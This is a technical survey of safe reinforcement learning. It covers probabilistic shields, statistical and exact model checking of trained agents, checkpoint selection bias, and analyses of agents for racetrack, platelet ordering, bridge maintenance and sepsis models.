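*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the limit on the probability of failure is above zero, no shield can in general keep every agent within the limit and also leave every safe agent alone. In the paper's example, an agent reaches one of two states, each with probability 0.5. Both states offer a safe action and one that leads to certain failure. If the limit is 0.5, an agent may choose the bad action in one of the states but not in both. The shield observes the agent in only one state per run, so it cannot tell an acceptable agent from an unacceptable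 one. To guarantee safety, it must set in advance how much risk to allow in each state, and so it interferes with some acceptable agents.

A shield can limit the total risk if it keeps track of earlier steps. MASA's *Probabilistic Shielding*, part of a library for safe reinforcement learning, describes a Gymnasium wrapper that does this by adding a remaining risk budget to each state. On the cliff, an agent with a budget of 1% could take one step with a risk of 0.9%, but it would then have about 0.1% left and would have to walk away. The wrapper requires the transition probabilities, or at least a small model of the dangers.

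### When only the probabilities are missing

Developers sometimes know what can happen in an environment but not how likely it is. For example, they may know that a robot can slip left or right but not how often it does. Brorholt and colleagues have the agent count the outcomes of its actions during training. One of their methods uses these counts to calculate an interval for each transition probability, and PRISM then computes a range for the risk of each action.

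If this range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The robust shield is safer, but it may stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

Collecting enough data can take a long time. After 100 attempts at an action, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in a single estimated probability at about 0.14 with 95% confidence. If a model has 1,000 transitions and all the intervals have to be correct at once with 95% confidence, the bound for each rises to about 0.23. Reducing it to 0.14 again takes almost three times as many attempts.

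### Guarantee, effort and reach

| Approach | What the user provides | Result | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyDSMC | Agent, properties, bounds for sound methods | Interval for one agent's performance in the simulator | Any Gymnasium environment |
| TempestPy with MinigridSafe | Grid, safety property, threshold | Limit on the risk of each action outside dangerous states | Small grid worlds |
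| TempestPy with a handwritten model | PRISM model, mapping from observations, safety property, threshold | The same limit, if the model and mapping are correct | Environments whose dangers fit into a small discrete model |
| Shield with learned probabilities | Possible transitions, safety property, threshold | A limit that depends on the estimated probabilities | Finite environments with a known structure |

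Of these tools, PyDSMC takes the least effort and is the only one that works directly with Atari and MuJoCo. But it doesn't provide a best possible value to compare with the Minigrid agent's 49%, and it measures an agent without making it safer.

TempestPy makes an agent safer but doesn't evaluate the agent. A shielded agent that never moves may be perfectly safe, so users still have to check whether it reaches its goal. TempestPy's shields are Gymnasium wrappers, so in principle a user could run PyDSMC on the shielded environment to check this. At least for environments without adversaries, COOL-MC could also compute an agent's exact probability of success from the PRISM models that MinigridSafe generates.

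TempestPy is limited mainly by the size of the model, because it stores every state individually. COOL-MC saves memory by following only one policy's choices, but TempestPy cannot do this because it needs the risk of every action. On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent and three moving obstacles have 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations of positions. Leaving out details that do not affect the risk can make the model much smaller. In a Pac-Man game with 50 coins, recording which coins remain multiplies the number of states by up to 2⁵⁰, but the coins do not affect the danger from the ghosts. MASA's *Shielding* includes a tutorial on this kind of simplification.

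Pranger and Könighofer plan to use compressed representations of the state space to handle larger models. They also want to write translators for other libraries, including Isaac Lab, which simulates robots. That translator would have to divide continuous positions and speeds into a finite number of states without hiding any dangers.

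## What formal checking shows that training curves do not

Reinforcement learning researchers usually judge an agent by its training curve, a graph of its return during training. The learning program collects these returns anyway, so the curve takes no extra effort. According to Gros and colleagues, even the papers that introduced deep Q-learning, PPO and other influential algorithms typically assess agents this way. The developers of MoGym and PyDSMC compared training curves with separate tests of the same agents and found large differences. Most of these findings come from better statistics, and anyone with a simulator could obtain similar ones. A formal model adds other results, most importantly the best performance any agent could achieve.

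### Curves for one seed or several

Training relies on random numbers, for example for the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory actions. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, and training with a different seed usually produces a different agent. Gros and colleagues describe three common ways of reporting the results:

- the curve for a single seed, smoothed by averaging over recent steps, often without a confidence interval;
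- the mean over several seeds, with the standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval;
- the mean over several seeds, with the lowest and highest values.

A mean over seeds describes how well a training method usually works, but a developer normally deploys one agent, probably the best one. Suppose nine of ten training runs produce agents that score 0 and the tenth produces one that scores 100. The mean is 10, and Student's t method gives a 95% interval from about −13 to 33. This interval describes the training method reasonably well, but the best agent's score is far outside it. The range from 0 to 100 includes that score but does not show how precisely it was measured.

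### Why the training return is misleading

During training, an agent explores by trying actions that its policy would not choose. Suppose a robot has learned a safe 20-step path beside a cliff. While exploring, it takes a random action 10% of the time, and a quarter of these actions make it fall. Its chance of completing the path in training is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, although it would always succeed without exploration.

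Exploration can also make an agent look better than it is. A robot whose policy would move it back and forth between two cells forever may still reach its goal in training, because a random move eventually breaks the loop.

Each point on the curve is also an average over few episodes. If an agent succeeds half the time, an average over 100 episodes has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Averaging over more episodes reduces this error, but the policy changes during those episodes and the average can hide the change. The training curves in the MoGym paper show the mean return of the last 500 episodes. An agent that succeeded in the first 250 of these and failed in the rest would have the same average as one that did the reverse. The average would also hardly move if the policy switched between good and bad every few dozen episodes.

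### Training curves compared with separate tests

This kind of averaging may explain what MoGym's developers saw on Racetrack. They saved the network every 1,000 training episodes and used deep statistical model checking to estimate each saved network's probability of reaching the goal. Late in training the return was quite stable, but this probability kept rising and falling, from about 20% to almost the best possible value. Stopping at an unlucky moment would have produced an agent that fails about four times out of five. On cdrive.2, the city driving problem, most of the saved networks were close to optimal, so it mattered much less when training stopped.

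However, part of the mismatch could come from comparing different quantities. The curve shows a discounted return, which also depends on how quickly the car reaches the goal, while the tests measured a probability.

PyDSMC's developers avoided this problem by comparing the return in training with that in separate test runs. They used PPO to train agents on Racetrack and MinigridSafe, and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm suited to continuous actions, to train agents for the simulated robot Half Cheetah. After every training step, they ran extra episodes without exploration and used them only for measurement. For the comparisons with several seeds, they trained ten agents per environment.

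In most places, the training curve and the test results each lay outside the other's 95% confidence interval. This is unsurprising for the best of the ten agents, which should differ from the average. But Gros and colleagues found similar gaps when they averaged the test results over all ten seeds, which is a fairer comparison. They do not summarise the size of the gaps in numbers. The size matters more than how often the results fall outside the interval, because with enough test runs the interval becomes so narrow that even an unimportant difference falls outside it.

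In the single-seed runs on Racetrack and MinigridSafe, the training curve also peaked at a different point from the test results. An agent chosen at the training peak performed substantially worse than the best one available.

Gros and colleagues also looked for cases where the training curve was good enough, and found some. In these cases, either the two curves were nearly the same or the agent chosen from the training curve performed about as well as the best one. They call such cases rare, but three environments and two training algorithms are too few to estimate how common they are. A developer who has only the training curve can't tell whether it is reliable. Testing after every step takes a lot of computation, so Gros and colleagues recommend testing at regular intervals instead.

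### The best achievable result

MoGym's developers computed the exact maximum probability of reaching the goal, which test runs do not show. Their best cdrive.2 agent reached its goal in an estimated 86.57% of runs, compared with a maximum of 86.45%. For Racetrack, the figures are 97.30% and 99.99%.

Almost all of the cdrive.2 agent's failures are unavoidable, so more training would be pointless, even though its success rate is much lower than the Racetrack agent's. The Racetrack agent fails about 270 times as often as the best policy, and would still fail more than 100 times as often if its true success rate were one percentage point higher than the estimate.

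The cdrive.2 estimate exceeds the maximum because of sampling error. In a test of 18,445 runs, an optimal agent's measured success rate has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, so about a third of such tests would give 86.57% or more. The developers also reported the highest estimate among several saved networks, which makes a slight overestimate more likely.

Model checkers can compute such limits for other questions too. In the sepsis model, treatment decisions can move the survival rate between 63.3% and 87.51%, so an agent with a 75% survival rate is only about halfway between the worst and best possible results. Gross also found that no policy can reduce the probability of very low blood pressure below 52.74%, or that of severe organ dysfunction below 44.28%. Without knowing these limits, a developer who saw these conditions in half of all test runs might blame the agent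 and keep retraining it. The two limits may require different policies, though, so one agent might not be able to reach both, or to reach either while keeping survival at its maximum.

### Choosing among checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Developers often save many and deploy the one with the best test result, but that result tends to overstate the checkpoint's performance.

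For example, if a developer tests 100 checkpoints in 100 runs each, and every checkpoint succeeds with probability 0.9, a particular checkpoint has only about a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least 97 times. The chance that at least one of the 100 checkpoints does is about 54%. The developer who picks the best checkpoint would then report a success rate of 97% or more for an agent that is no better than the others.

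One solution is to require that all the estimates are accurate at once. For 95% confidence across 100 checkpoints, each test may miss with a probability of at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. With an error of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives

k ≥ ln(2/0.0005) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 41,471.

Each checkpoint therefore needs about 41,500 runs instead of 18,445, for a total of more than four million across all checkpoints. The result is then valid for whichever checkpoint the developer picks.

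Testing in two rounds usually takes fewer runs. The first round would test each of the 100 checkpoints in 738 runs, or 73,800 in total, which is enough for an error of 0.05 per checkpoint. The developer then picks the best one and tests it in 18,445 new runs. The rough first round may miss a slightly better checkpoint, but the new estimate is free of selection bias because the developer chose the checkpoint before seeing these results.

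Selection bias also affects the published comparisons. In the PyDSMC experiments, the peak of the test results is the highest of many estimates, so the loss from choosing the wrong checkpoint is probably a little smaller than it looks. On Racetrack, the allowed error in the MoGym experiments was one percentage point, which is far too small to explain a range from 20% to 97%. Exact model checking avoids this bias because its probabilities contain no sampling error, so the checkpoint with the highest of 100 exact values is the best of them in the model.

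### Using test results to guide training

An average success rate can hide positions where the agent does badly. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time from easy positions and 20% of the time from hard ones, and 95% of episodes start in easy positions, its overall success rate is still about 95%. In ordinary training, the agent also practices the hard positions in only one episode in 20.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by alternating between training and deep statistical model checking. The model checking identifies regions where the agent performs poorly, and the next training phase concentrates on them. If the success rate from the hard positions in the example rose from 20% to 80%, the overall rate would rise by only three percentage points, so a training curve would barely show a major improvement in safety.

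*DSMC Evaluation Stages* also addresses a mismatch between rewards and requirements. Rewards that directly represent safety tend to be hard to learn from, so developers often train with a substitute such as a discounted return. The tests can still measure the probability that the agent meets the actual requirement, and the results can guide training. In experiments with deep Q-learning on Racetrack, the method made returns more consistent across complex maps and raised the probability of reaching the goal when the agent trained on a discounted reward.

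Gros, Müller and colleagues developed this approach into a framework called RARE in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*. Restoring a state means putting the agent back into a situation it has been in before, so that it can practise from there. Regret is the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible performance. When an agent succeeds 20% of the time in some region, more practice there is worthwhile if the best policy would succeed 95% of the time, but not if 20% is the maximum. A model checker can compute this maximum for a small model, but for larger problems the training program has to estimate it.

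Scherer (2025) describes RARE as promising but notes that researchers had demonstrated it only in discrete settings. Both methods use simulation, so they can work without a formal model if the simulator can start from a chosen state. PyDSMC's developers plan to integrate it into both.

### Explanations and what-if questions

A model checker can also give more detail about a policy's behaviour. The platelet ordering agent's best average return in training was −47.13, which combines penalties for unmet demand and expired units. Gross computed a 2.9% probability that the agent runs out of stock within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability that it fills its 30-unit store in that time, which another policy could avoid entirely. Gross treats a full store as a sign of potential waste, but platelets expire after five days even in a half-empty store, so 1.1% is not the probability of waste.

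Another query computed the probability that the stock runs out without first falling below 5 units. The result is 1.5%, about half the total probability of running out. Gross concludes that a manager would have some warning in the other half of cases. This may be too optimistic, because the query excludes every run in which the stock was below 5 at any earlier time. If the stock fell to 4, recovered, and suddenly dropped to zero two months later, the run would count as one with a warning. Sudden shortages therefore make up at least half of all shortages.

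COOL-MC can also remove one of the network's inputs and recompute the probabilities, a method called feature pruning. Removing the number of the freshest units raises the probability of running out of stock more than elevenfold, to roughly a third, so the agent clearly depends on this input. But pruning has the same effect as always setting that number to zero, which can create combinations of inputs that never occurred in training. The size of the increase therefore also reflects how the network responds to unfamiliar inputs.

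Removing the number of pending orders changes nothing. Gross suggests that the agent learned to infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that there is probably never a pending order when the agent chooses, because every order in the model arrives before the next ordering decision.

Gross tested the effect of replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The agent orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states, yet the probability of running out of stock barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the agent places these orders when it already has plenty of stock. The blood bank may also rarely enter these states, since 11.8% of states can account for far less than 11.8% of the time. Computing how often the agent orders 14 units would distinguish the two explanations.

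The bridge study used a similar test to find a fault in the agent's behaviour. The model ends after 20 years, so the agent is not penalised if a bridge fails in year 21. Gross changed the network's year input so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to about 7.5%, which means that the agent had learned to do less effective maintenance towards the end. This makes sense under the model's rules, because a neglected bridge loses at most one condition level per year and a bridge at level 5 therefore cannot reach level 0 in the remaining four years. An owner who needs the bridges for longer should change the reward or extend the model.

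Such analyses can mislead if the labels do not match what happens in the model. Gross reports that the bridge agent never chooses to leave all three bridges alone. But the labels record the network's choice, and the simulator carries out no maintenance when that choice costs more than the remaining budget. The agent's most common choice costs 4 units, and its budget is 10 units per four-year cycle, so it can afford this choice only twice per cycle. Some of the maintenance it chooses may therefore never happen. A label for the action carried out would show how often this occurs.

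In the sepsis study, the agent matched the best possible policy, so its survival probability gave no reason for concern. But feature pruning showed that it relies mainly on the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. In a separate analysis, this was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross warns that such an agent may continue earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition, and could fail outside the model. The training method may have encouraged this reliance, because the network learned to imitate a known policy on a fixed set of 716 clinical states and could use whichever input best distinguished them.

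### What careful testing can do without a model

Many of these results do not require a formal model. In any simulator, a developer can switch off exploration, keep the policy fixed, run enough episodes and report a confidence interval. PyDSMC automates this, and its comparisons on Half Cheetah used no formal model. Even MoGym's finding about the Racetrack checkpoints came from simulated runs. A hundred runs per checkpoint would have been enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from 97%.

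Simulation can also answer many what-if questions. In a case like the platelet study, a manager would probably only want to know whether smaller orders make shortages noticeably more common. About 2,200 runs for each version of the policy would be enough to detect a change of more than one percentage point. Measuring the study's difference between 2.9% and 2.87% to within 0.03 percentage points would take about 2.4 million runs for each version.

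| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Performance of the trained agent without exploration | Test runs |
| Large differences between checkpoints | Test runs |
| Regions where the agent performs badly | Test runs from chosen starting states |
| Effects of removing an input or replacing an action | Test runs, or exact checking for very small effects |
| Best and worst performance of any policy | Formal model |
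| Proof that an event can never happen | Formal model |
| Worst case over choices the agent does not control | Formal model |

A proof can distinguish actions an agent never takes from actions it takes very rarely. According to Gross, the platelet agent never orders certain quantities, while it takes about 400 million steps on average before it first orders 19 units. No realistic number of test runs would reveal this difference. It hardly matters for a blood bank, but it would if the rare action were to open a valve or shut down a pump.

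Knowing the optimum is more useful in practice. Good test runs could have revealed the platelet agent's 2.9% risk of running out of stock, but a manager might have accepted it as unavoidable when demand is unpredictable. The full model puts the minimum risk near zero, so the manager has reason to ask how much of this risk is worth taking to save platelets.
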